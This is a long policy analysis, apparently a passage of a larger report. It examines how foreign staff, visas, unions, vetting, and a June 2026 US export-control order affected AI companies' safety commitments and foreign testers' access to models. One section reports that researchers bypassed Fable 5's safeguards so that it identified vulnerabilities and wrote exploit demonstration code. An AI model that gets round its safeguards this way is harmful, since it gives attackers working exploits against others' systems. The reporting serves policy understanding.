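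In November 2026, after the Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan proposed turning the bill into a federal minimum that states could exceed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. A company that follows one standard across the country would still have to meet the strictest state's rules. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan hasn't released the full text. The new Democratic majorities, at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, are too small to override a presidential veto without Republican votes. State laws will therefore probably remain the main source of binding safety duties in the United States for some time.

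## Staff, founders and directors from several countries

Safety laws such as SB 53 rely partly on employees to report violations. Whether an employee speaks up may depend on their visa, their contract, the labour law where they work and whether they agree with the company about who poses the danger. These often vary with nationality or location, so an international workforce could be more or less likely than a domestic one to object to a broken promise.

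### Where researchers and founders come from

Frontier AI companies don't publish the national origins of their research staff, as Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) notes, so the best figures describe wider groups. From 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference, one of the field's most selective, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced the 100 of Chinese origin who were working in the United States at the time. It used the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough proxy for origin. Ben's Bites' *87 of the top 100 Chinese AI researchers* reports the result.

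Other studies count founders. Axios's *Immigrant founders are the norm in key U.S. AI firms* (2025) reports an Institute for Progress analysis of American companies on Forbes's 2025 list of top AI startups. NFAP's *Immigrants and US Billion Dollar Companies* (2026) covers startups in all sectors.

| Group | Date | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI researchers in the United States | July 2023 | About 70% were foreign-born or foreign-educated | Georgetown's CSET, cited by Just Security |
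| Authors at NeurIPS and other leading AI conferences | 2024 | 38% took their first degree in China | MacroPolo, cited by Just Security |
| 100 researchers of Chinese origin working in the United States in 2019 | 2025 | 87 were still doing research there | Carnegie Endowment |
| 42 leading US AI startups | 2025 | 25 (60%) had an immigrant founder | Axios |
| 775 US startups worth at least $1 billion | April 2026 | 455 (59%) had an immigrant founder | NFAP |

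The share of leading AI startups with an immigrant founder may have fallen slightly, from 65% to 60%, but the difference is only three companies and could easily be chance. Axios' *Immigrants play outsize role in the AI game* (2023) reported the 65% figure and named South Africa, Canada and Poland as birthplaces of OpenAI founders.

None of these figures measures citizenship. An Indian-born founder who became an American citizen decades ago counts as an immigrant, and an American who studied in Toronto counts as foreign-educated, but neither needs a visa or raises a deemed-export problem. CSET's *Most of America's Most Promising AI Startups Have Immigrant Founders* includes founders who have since left the United States. The figures also don't show who works on safety or who is senior enough to delay a release. Frontier companies now keep much of their research secret, so conference authors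 are an imperfect guide to their staff.

The Hoover Institution found that the pool of authors at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had grown from 223 to 356, and concluded that China now trains many frontier researchers who never pass through the United States. Any effect of an international workforce on safety commitments is therefore probably smaller at DeepSeek than at companies with more international staff.

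### How an international workforce could matter

Foreign staff may be less willing than the company's home government to treat that government's military aims as a reason to relax a safety commitment. Some also work in countries with stronger legal protections for unions or whistleblowers. An office abroad can bring a company closer to a foreign testing body. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of UK AISI, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, so he knows how developers test their models. Such links can help a testing body know what to ask for, but the US order of June 2026 showed that they can't give it access to a model.

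Having staff from several countries may also weaken a company's safety commitments. An employee whose right to live in a country depends on their job has more to lose from criticising their employer. A company that fears espionage may show test results to fewer people, leaving fewer people able to object to them. Staff from rival countries may disagree about whose security a safety policy is supposed to protect, which makes it harder for them to defend the policy together.

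### DeepMind's London staff and Google's military contracts

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Defense Department use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the deal, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Alphabet employs about 190,000 people, so the signatories were roughly 0.3% of its staff, though presumably a larger share of those who build the models.

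In London, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition for the CWU and another union, Unite. They wanted Google to restore its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. They also asked for an independent ethics body and a right to refuse work on moral grounds. Google stressed that its staff as a whole had not voted, so the 98% doesn't measure support among all DeepMind staff.

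Google rejected voluntary recognition on 19 May but agreed to talks through ACAS, the state-backed conciliation service, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Reuters explains that if such talks fail, unions can ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent body, to order recognition. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reports that, as of 1 December, the staff were about to hold a vote covering 1,200 people. Her article is sympathetic to the union and relies mostly on anonymous union supporters.

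Winning that vote would not by itself give staff a say over military work. In their *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, the unions ask to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and Steinhorn reports that DeepMind uses this limited scope to argue that staff can't negotiate over contracts and technologies. Google could still accept an ethics body voluntarily, and a recognised union would be better placed to press Google to do so, because DeepMind can't easily replace its researchers.

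American law may protect safety campaigners about as well, in a different way. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* explains that when two or more workers act together, a company can't fire them for organising or for striking over working conditions, even if they have no recognised union. They lose this protection if they strike over a safety issue unrelated to their work, but many safety issues are related to it, such as the staffing of safety teams or the automation of researchers' own jobs. The essay argues that the law matters less than the scarcity of leading researchers, since a company would hesitate to dismiss a dozen of them whatever their legal position.

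UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees* reports that Google let another union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices to comply with a new right of access under British law. The agreement excludes DeepMind, where a separate one is expected.

### The clause against criticism

Two departures from DeepMind in October 2026 exposed a contract term that could stop staff from reporting a broken promise. Sofia Liguori, an Italian research engineer in London, resigned over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries. Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) emphasises that she was objecting to current contracts, not speculative dangers from future AI. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* reports that she had organised a demonstration outside the office in February and came to think that petitions were too weak and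 the staff should have gone on strike.

Liguori also revealed that her contract barred her from criticising Google for life. Andreas Kirsch, a senior researcher who had left earlier that month, published the clause from his own agreement and said he had formally complained about it in September without result. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, Section 43J of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 cancels such a term where it would prevent a protected disclosure. The disclosure must be in the public interest and tend to show a specified failure, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to health and safety.

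Abandoning a voluntary safety framework might not count as any of these. An employee who wanted to say that Google had quietly dropped a promised test would have to argue that this endangered health and safety, and might reasonably decide that speaking up was too risky. One employee told The Washington Post that even an unenforceable clause could intimidate people.

Soon after the clause became public, on 30 October, a Google executive told staff that the company wouldn't enforce it against people who leave. Four days later a spokesperson said that new contracts no longer restricted criticism after employment. Steinhorn reports that Google is also considering changes to existing contracts. These changes gave staff more freedom to speak, but the Pentagon deal stayed in place.

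This result is hard to attribute to London. Liguori found no other frontier company with such a restrictive clause, so British staff may have started with less freedom to speak than their American counterparts at other companies. Publicity seems to have succeeded where Kirsch's internal complaint under British whistleblowing rules did not. The episode also doesn't show that foreign staff are especially hostile to American military work. In 2018 Google dropped Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, after thousands of employees from its largely American workforce signed a petition and several resigned. Employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting have since reduced their bargaining power, which could explain the different outcomes without nationality playing a part.

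### The staff letters of March and July 2026

In March 2026, nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*. They signed it during the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use of Claude. Google and OpenAI nonetheless have agreements that let the Pentagon use their models for any lawful purpose.

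Google's agreement reportedly contains a version of what the signatories wanted. Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* cites a report that the deals exclude domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But the companies have no right to veto the government's decisions about use. Staff pressure may have influenced the wording, but employees have little to hold Google to because the company can't enforce these exclusions.

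In the July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 signatories from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic asked for a collective slowdown in AI development. This request was closer to a safety commitment than the demands about military contracts, and it also addressed the companies' usual excuse about competition.

In September, after the letter, Dario Amodei called for slower development and Demis Hassabis supported him. Anthropic later delayed training its next model. The letter may have helped by showing executives that many of their own researchers would accept a delay. But serious cyber incidents involving AI agents happened over the same months and would have been reason enough on their own.

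Neither letter is good evidence about international staff, because the published totals don't break the signatories down by nationality or visa status. If foreigners on temporary visas signed less often than permanent residents in similar jobs, that would support the idea that visas discourage dissent. A DeepMind employee in London told Steinhorn that Americans worry more about AI's threat to humanity and less about contracts with war departments, which may be true but is one person's impression.

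### Yao Shunyu's departure from Anthropic

Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist who worked on Claude, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in September 2025. (He is not the AI researcher of the same name who left OpenAI and joined Tencent.) In a post on his personal website, he attributed about 40% of his decision to Anthropic's statements about China. He objected particularly to Anthropic's announcement of its rule on Chinese-owned customers, which he read as calling China an adversarial nation. He added that most people at Anthropic would probably disagree with that description. Most of the other 60% involved internal information that he said he couldn't share.

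Anthropic kept the rule, which it had presented as a security measure. Yao thought the accompanying language treated his country as the danger. A company that justifies its safety policy by citing a foreign country as an enemy may lose staff from that country, including some who support the rest of the policy. But Yao didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking a safety commitment, and more than half of his reasons remain unknown, so his case shows only that this kind of disagreement can contribute to a resignation.

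### Visas and the cost of dissent

Foreign workers in the United States on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled staff, generally have up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Many spend years waiting for permanent residence. In the main route for employees, the employer must first show the Labor Department that no qualified American is available, a process called PERM. Somebody who quits in protest at the wrong stage may have to restart the process with a new employer.

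The US government made this route harder to use in autumn 2026. On 8 October the Labor Department suspended eight employers from PERM, according to WilmerHale's *Despite Midterms Shake-Up, Companies Should Continue To Prepare For Enhanced Scrutiny* (2026). One of them was Microsoft, the programme's largest user. A proposal announced on 16 November would stop employers from using PERM within two years of laying off Americans in similar roles, according to the Korea Times' *Trump administration targets further limits on skilled foreign workers* (2026). It would also end an exemption for scientists of "exceptional ability", which could describe many AI researchers.

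Law360's *DHS Eyes Up To $100K Foreign Student Work Program Fee* reports a proposed charge of $70,000 for foreign students to work in their fields, with $30,000 more for those in science and technology. If an employer paid the fee for a recent graduate, that researcher might feel less free to resign over a safety test a few months later.

Visa rules probably weaken the position of junior staff more than that of famous researchers. Some permanent residence categories let people of extraordinary ability apply without an employer, and a rival laboratory would readily sponsor a well-known scientist. Famous researchers may therefore need a job to keep a visa, but they don't need to stay in their current one. Less prominent engineers, who may be the ones who run a test or notice that nobody ran it, have fewer alternatives. There is no direct evidence that either group stays silent because of visas.

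Leaving the country is even less common. Of the Chinese researchers in the Carnegie study, 87% were still in American research after six years, despite the difficulties many report. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) says that some are afraid to travel abroad because officials might not let them back in. That fear could also keep them away from safety meetings and joint work with testing bodies in other countries.

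### Insider risk and vetting

Companies have a serious reason to vet their staff. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential material about Google's AI data centres to a personal account while secretly working with companies in China. A similar theft of model weights would let the thief run the model without its safeguards.

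Just Security proposes vetting employees according to what they can access. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. People who use unreleased models or run tests for weapons and cyberattack risks would have their travel, business ties and continuing contacts with certain countries reviewed. The few who can move raw weights or disable safeguards would face continuous monitoring and scrutiny closer to that for a government clearance. Such a review is meant to find undisclosed business ties like Ding's, and it could also find them among American citizens.

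Californian law makes thorough background checks harder. An employer that commissions certain background reports must tell the candidate what the investigation covers and provide a copy of the report on request. Tom Lyons, of a group that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. This would protect intelligence sources, but employees might never learn why they were refused. Staff who suspected that criticizing the company or the government could count against them would then have another reason to keep quiet.

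US export controls could keep some foreign employees out of safety research. To check whether a model can help build a chemical weapon, testers try to make it produce dangerous information, some of which may fall under the controls. Each licence application covers one foreign employee, and the company must keep that person away from the work while it waits. Under the stricter rules for military technology, the US government's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security therefore expects companies to exclude some of them from weapons-risk tests. The excluded researchers could still help make the models more capable.

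A complete ban on foreign employees would do far more harm. Just Security cites a report by The Information that officials considered barring them from frontier models altogether, until the industry objected. Since China is the largest foreign source of elite AI researchers, a ban would presumably remove many safety specialists too. RAND, which studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals, warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and shut out small firms.

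Federal policy so far offers AI companies help with vetting more than it imposes duties on them. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, includes personnel vetting in the help that security agencies may give willing AI companies. The later PERM and student-fee measures are labour-market rules that make foreign staff harder to hire but do not screen them for espionage.

### Directors and trustees

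Directors and trustees can do much more than employees to keep or abandon a commitment, since they approve policy and don't normally depend on the company for a visa. Companies rarely publish the citizenship of directors and trustees, so the table uses birthplace or reported nationality, drawn from company announcements and official biographies to early 2026. The foreign backgrounds it lists are examples, not a full count.

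| Body | Members with a foreign background | Members with a government security background |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's board | Chris Liddell (New Zealand) | None prominent, though Liddell was a White House deputy chief of staff |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar (born in Mexico) | Richard Fontaine, a former National Security Council official |
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Adebayo Ogunlesi (born in Nigeria) | Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency |
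| Alphabet's board | Sundar Pichai (born in India), Sergey Brin (born in the Soviet Union) | None prominent |
| Meta's board | Patrick Collison (Ireland), Charlie Songhurst (United Kingdom) | Robert Kimmitt, a former National Security Council official |

All the security experience in the table is American. Nakasone also joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in 2024, so a former head of an American intelligence agency helps decide whether a model is safe to release. He may well be more alert than most directors to stolen weights and cyberattacks. It is less clear that he, or anyone else with this background, would take a danger mainly to people abroad as seriously.

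Research in other industries gives little reason to expect that foreign directors improve oversight. *Globalizing the Boardroom* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2012) examined large American companies with independent directors who lived abroad. These companies made better acquisitions in the directors' home regions. But the directors missed more board meetings, and their companies were more likely to misreport their accounts and less likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor results. Distance could matter even more at an AI company, where a board may have only days to consider a test result that suggests a model is dangerous.

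Directors' experience with foreign rules seems more likely to improve safety than their living abroad. Iliev and Roth found in *Director Expertise and Corporate Sustainability* (2023) that American companies improved their environmental and social performance after their directors encountered new sustainability rules while serving on boards abroad. Similarly, an American director who had dealt with the EU AI Act at a European company might press for better testing at home. Nobody has tested this at AI companies, and with so few boards to compare, it would be hard to separate a director's influence from the regulators'.

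## The June 2026 order on foreign access and its effect on safety testing abroad

Foreign engineers and overseas testing bodies need access to a model to find dangers in it. In June 2026 the US government ended foreign access to two Anthropic models in one evening, without owning a share in the company or passing a new law. Access returned 18 days later, but in September British testers lacked access to another Anthropic model, with no public order explaining why.

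### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was meant for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had tried to break Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

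At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", in any country. The wording, quoted in News Times (2026), included deemed exports, so Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States also lost access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that "foreign person" covers people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, as well as organisations incorporated elsewhere. The order therefore presumably cut off engineers on H-1B visas but not those with green cards.

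Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check nationality in that time. An internet address suggests a customer's location but not their citizenship, so a filter by country would have admitted an Indian engineer in Seattle and shut out an American in Mumbai. Business customers would have had to check their own staff. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. The R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that export controls work only where officials can track physical goods, for example by serial number. Software used over the internet has nothing similar to track.

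Lutnick relaxed the order in a second letter on 26 June. Some American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure regained access to Mythos 5, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The letter did not exempt anyone from the controls on Fable 5. For four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could apparently use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, which had more safeguards. Commerce lifted all the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

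### The "is informed" letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends to tell a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Lawfare, the letter is confidential and takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a new rule. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security.

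The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the June letter and didn't have to. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications, but BIS can send an "is informed" letter without their approval. S&P Global (2026) reports that the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies.

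Lutnick cited two legal powers. The first, from a 2018 law, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second, from the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic didn't comply.

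The deemed-export rule, which covers releases of controlled technology to foreigners inside the United States, applies fairly well to a foreign Anthropic engineer who handles model weights, because anyone with the weights and the model's design has the working model. It applies much less well to customers, who send questions and receive answers but never see the weights or the code. Mayer Brown points out that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and that Congress was still considering a bill to let BIS regulate such access. The order therefore had a much stronger legal basis for a small number of employees than for almost everyone else who lost access to the models.

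Commerce could reply that customers can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, but Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing. The regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. It is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot's answers an export when the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make object code one.

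Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, before a court had decided whether access to a model is an export. The next company to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty, and it will probably comply before disputing the letter because it could face criminal penalties.

### Was the bypass dangerous?

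The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one. Officials feared that foreign military intelligence services would use the models in this way.

The government had reason to worry. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and nearly all human experts. Safeguards were the main difference between Mythos 5 and the model on public sale. An official who heard that someone had bypassed them could reasonably want to stop access before learning how much the bypass unlocked. Kessler told the committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and named CAISI as the body that does such assessments.

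Anthropic replied that the bypass unlocked no special capabilities. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If so, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners would do little to stop Chinese intelligence from producing it too. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

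Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion, and its comparison covered only the reported technique. The comparison could not rule out a worse bypass, and Anthropic itself says that perfect resistance is probably impossible. But Anthropic described its tests in some detail, while the government published neither the letter nor the evidence behind it. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better argument about this bypass.

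A ban on foreigners was also an odd remedy for a weak safeguard, because an American criminal could bypass the safeguard in the same way. Like most government conditions on foreign takeovers, the ban addressed security rather than safety. The shutdown protected against misuse by Americans only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish its American customers from its foreign ones.

Shareholders don't need votes to influence a release. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". If the report is right, an American shareholder with no general vote at Anthropic helped get a model withdrawn by going to the government. No foreign fund is publicly known to have done this.

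### What Anthropic promised to get its models back

Anthropic made several promises and one technical change, a new classifier. This smaller AI system checks what users ask and what the model answers, and blocks exchanges that look dangerous. According to Anthropic, it stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the older model Opus 4.8 answers instead.

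The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic doesn't say how many more, but even a small increase can matter because harmless requests are far more common than attempts to use the technique. Suppose 100 out of a million requests use the technique and the classifier stops 99 of them. If it also blocks an extra 0.1% of the harmless requests, that adds about 1,000 false alarms, or ten for each real attempt. Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work that other models would also do. The classifier may therefore have added little safety while noticeably hindering programmers, including those who defend networks.

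The promises about testing could matter more. Anthropic promised to give designated US government bodies expanded early access to any model that substantially advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It will also tell officials about serious bypasses of those safeguards, let them test the fixes, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic had worked with US government testers for nearly two years, so these promises mostly extend an existing practice. It made no equivalent promise to any foreign government.

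Outsiders will find it hard to check whether Anthropic keeps the three commitments listed in Lutnick's letter of 30 June: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for model releases, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms have not been disclosed. CAISI will know whether it received a model in time to test it properly, but the public won't unless one of the parties says so. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong, which is useful but second-hand evidence.

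Anthropic can amend its Responsible Scaling Policy by itself, but these promises are harder to withdraw because Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks them. The company has already experienced the effects of that requirement. But Commerce can also reimpose it "should circumstances change", and the letter sets no criteria for this and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The government could use the same threat to obtain something unrelated to safety, or it could stop insisting on the tests, in which case the promises would no longer bind Anthropic.

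Other developers also had reason to take the order as a warning. An executive order of 2 June had created a voluntary scheme in which companies could give the government a model up to 30 days before release, and it expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. But when asked how officials would get the next company to cooperate, Kessler cited "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

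### The missing standard and the people shut out

Neither companies nor governments had an agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a bypass on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily an attacker can put it to use
- how easily other people can find or obtain it

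Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. But companies made this proposal, and Commerce has not promised to follow it. The executive order also told officials to develop a classified process for deciding which models its scheme covers. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September the administration was still refusing to publish its AI security framework, and that groups on the left and right asked for its release.

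A secret threshold makes it harder for developers to plan their tests, because they can't know which result would lead to another order. It may also discourage people from sharing results. A researcher who reports a minor bypass must now consider that the government might withdraw the whole product, and a company might prefer to keep such reports private. Anthropic's promise to notify officials works against this, but it covers only significant bypasses and only Anthropic.

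The order also required a licence for every country, including allies, whereas the CFIUS rules make exceptions for some investors from allied countries. Members of Congress asked Commerce about this broad use of export controls in a letter of 18 June, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). The government may have reasoned that a Chinese intelligence service could open an account through a company in a friendly country. But the service could equally well use a company in the United States, which the order would not have stopped.

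Foreign staff lost access while Anthropic was repairing the safeguards. Before the launch, the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards. Any of them who were foreign persons presumably couldn't run either model for the first two weeks of the repair, unless Commerce gave them individual licences. Losing access plausibly harmed safety research, but Anthropic hasn't said how many people were affected or whether the work slowed.

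### The model that British testers didn't receive

Before the June 2026 order, British testers had unusually good access. In April 2026 UK AISI tested Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and a later version completed it in six, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Ministers used the first results to warn companies about the model in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), a week after Anthropic announced it.

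A minister confirmed in a House of Lords debate on 16 June that AISI had also tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release. One member of the Lords claimed that AISI had found ways around the safeguards, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister didn't confirm this. Either way, AISI had no legal power to delay the launch. The June order interrupted AISI's access only briefly, since *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a July evaluation of Mythos 5 by AISI.

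On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations had received it, and that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that, according to the FT, no developer had previously withheld a major model from AISI before launch. That seems to conflict with Politico's 2024 report that three of the four leading developers had yet to provide early access, though such testing was routine by 2026.

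AISI has since confirmed the lack of access. Its director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee in September that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's announcement similarly described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. British testers were therefore not singled out.

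The evidence of US government pressure is good but less direct. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* describes Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request, and the stated aim was to secure American systems before other countries received the models. Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI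 models*).

The same request may have kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI three weeks earlier, but this is not established. The senior official said that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model", which suggests that it did. *ΗΠΑ*, from the Greek news site Enikos, reports that Anthropic also said it was coordinating with the US government to give more international partners access. But AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in the same week, according to a British government spokesperson cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Either the policy had exceptions or American officials had finished with Astra first. Anthropic may also have held back without being asked, since Commerce could still reimpose the June controls and the company had reason to avoid irritating it over a foreign testing body. Anthropic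 has not publicly explained its decision.

The American argument for going first is partly reasonable, because a model that finds software vulnerabilities helps whoever has it to fix their own systems, and a few weeks' head start could be valuable. But the argument doesn't explain why AISI couldn't test the model in parallel, unless officials feared that AISI would leak or use it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the exclusion a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right about capacity, replacing British tests with American ones may leave dangers undiscovered.

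### Access in Europe and at other companies

The EU waited longer than Britain. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September, after months of talks and three months after the model's release. It did not yet have Mythos 5.1. In February AISI had estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the tasks that the best models can complete become about 1.6 times as long during a three-month delay (2^(3 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 1.6). The actual increase may be larger, because AISI found that newer models had exceeded the trend.

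The Commission has legal powers to evaluate models, whereas ENISA's talks were voluntary. Even so, an American developer that needs a US licence might have to break one government's law to obey the other's, or stop selling the model in Europe.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US government had dropped its request to Britain and that American developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, says that representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't name the others, so his statement doesn't show whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test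 latest AI models, minister says* quotes his warning that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

AISI's results of 1 December are stronger evidence that its access to OpenAI's models has recovered. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it considered its hardest cyber test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and the network had no human defenders, so the test doesn't show that customers could use the models to break into a well-guarded company. *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber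 testini*, from the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, says that OpenAI reported AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

Companies in other countries benefit from such tests only if the testers can publish their findings. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy results by telling organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI plans to run the test on other companies' models.

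| Model | Developer | What is publicly known about foreign testers' access |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | AISI had results within about a week of the announcement in April |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | AISI tested both before release in June; ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | No organisation outside the United States had it in September |
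| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | AISI tested it before release |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Anthropic and OpenAI | The White House reportedly asked the companies to wait for a US review |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | AISI was testing it by 12 October |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | AISI tested a version before release |

Access therefore seems to have recovered more clearly at OpenAI and Google than at Anthropic. Two possible reasons are Anthropic's dispute with the administration and the fact that Mythos has fewer safeguards than the models companies sell to the public. Ownership and staffing don't explain the difference, since all three are American-controlled companies with many foreign employees.

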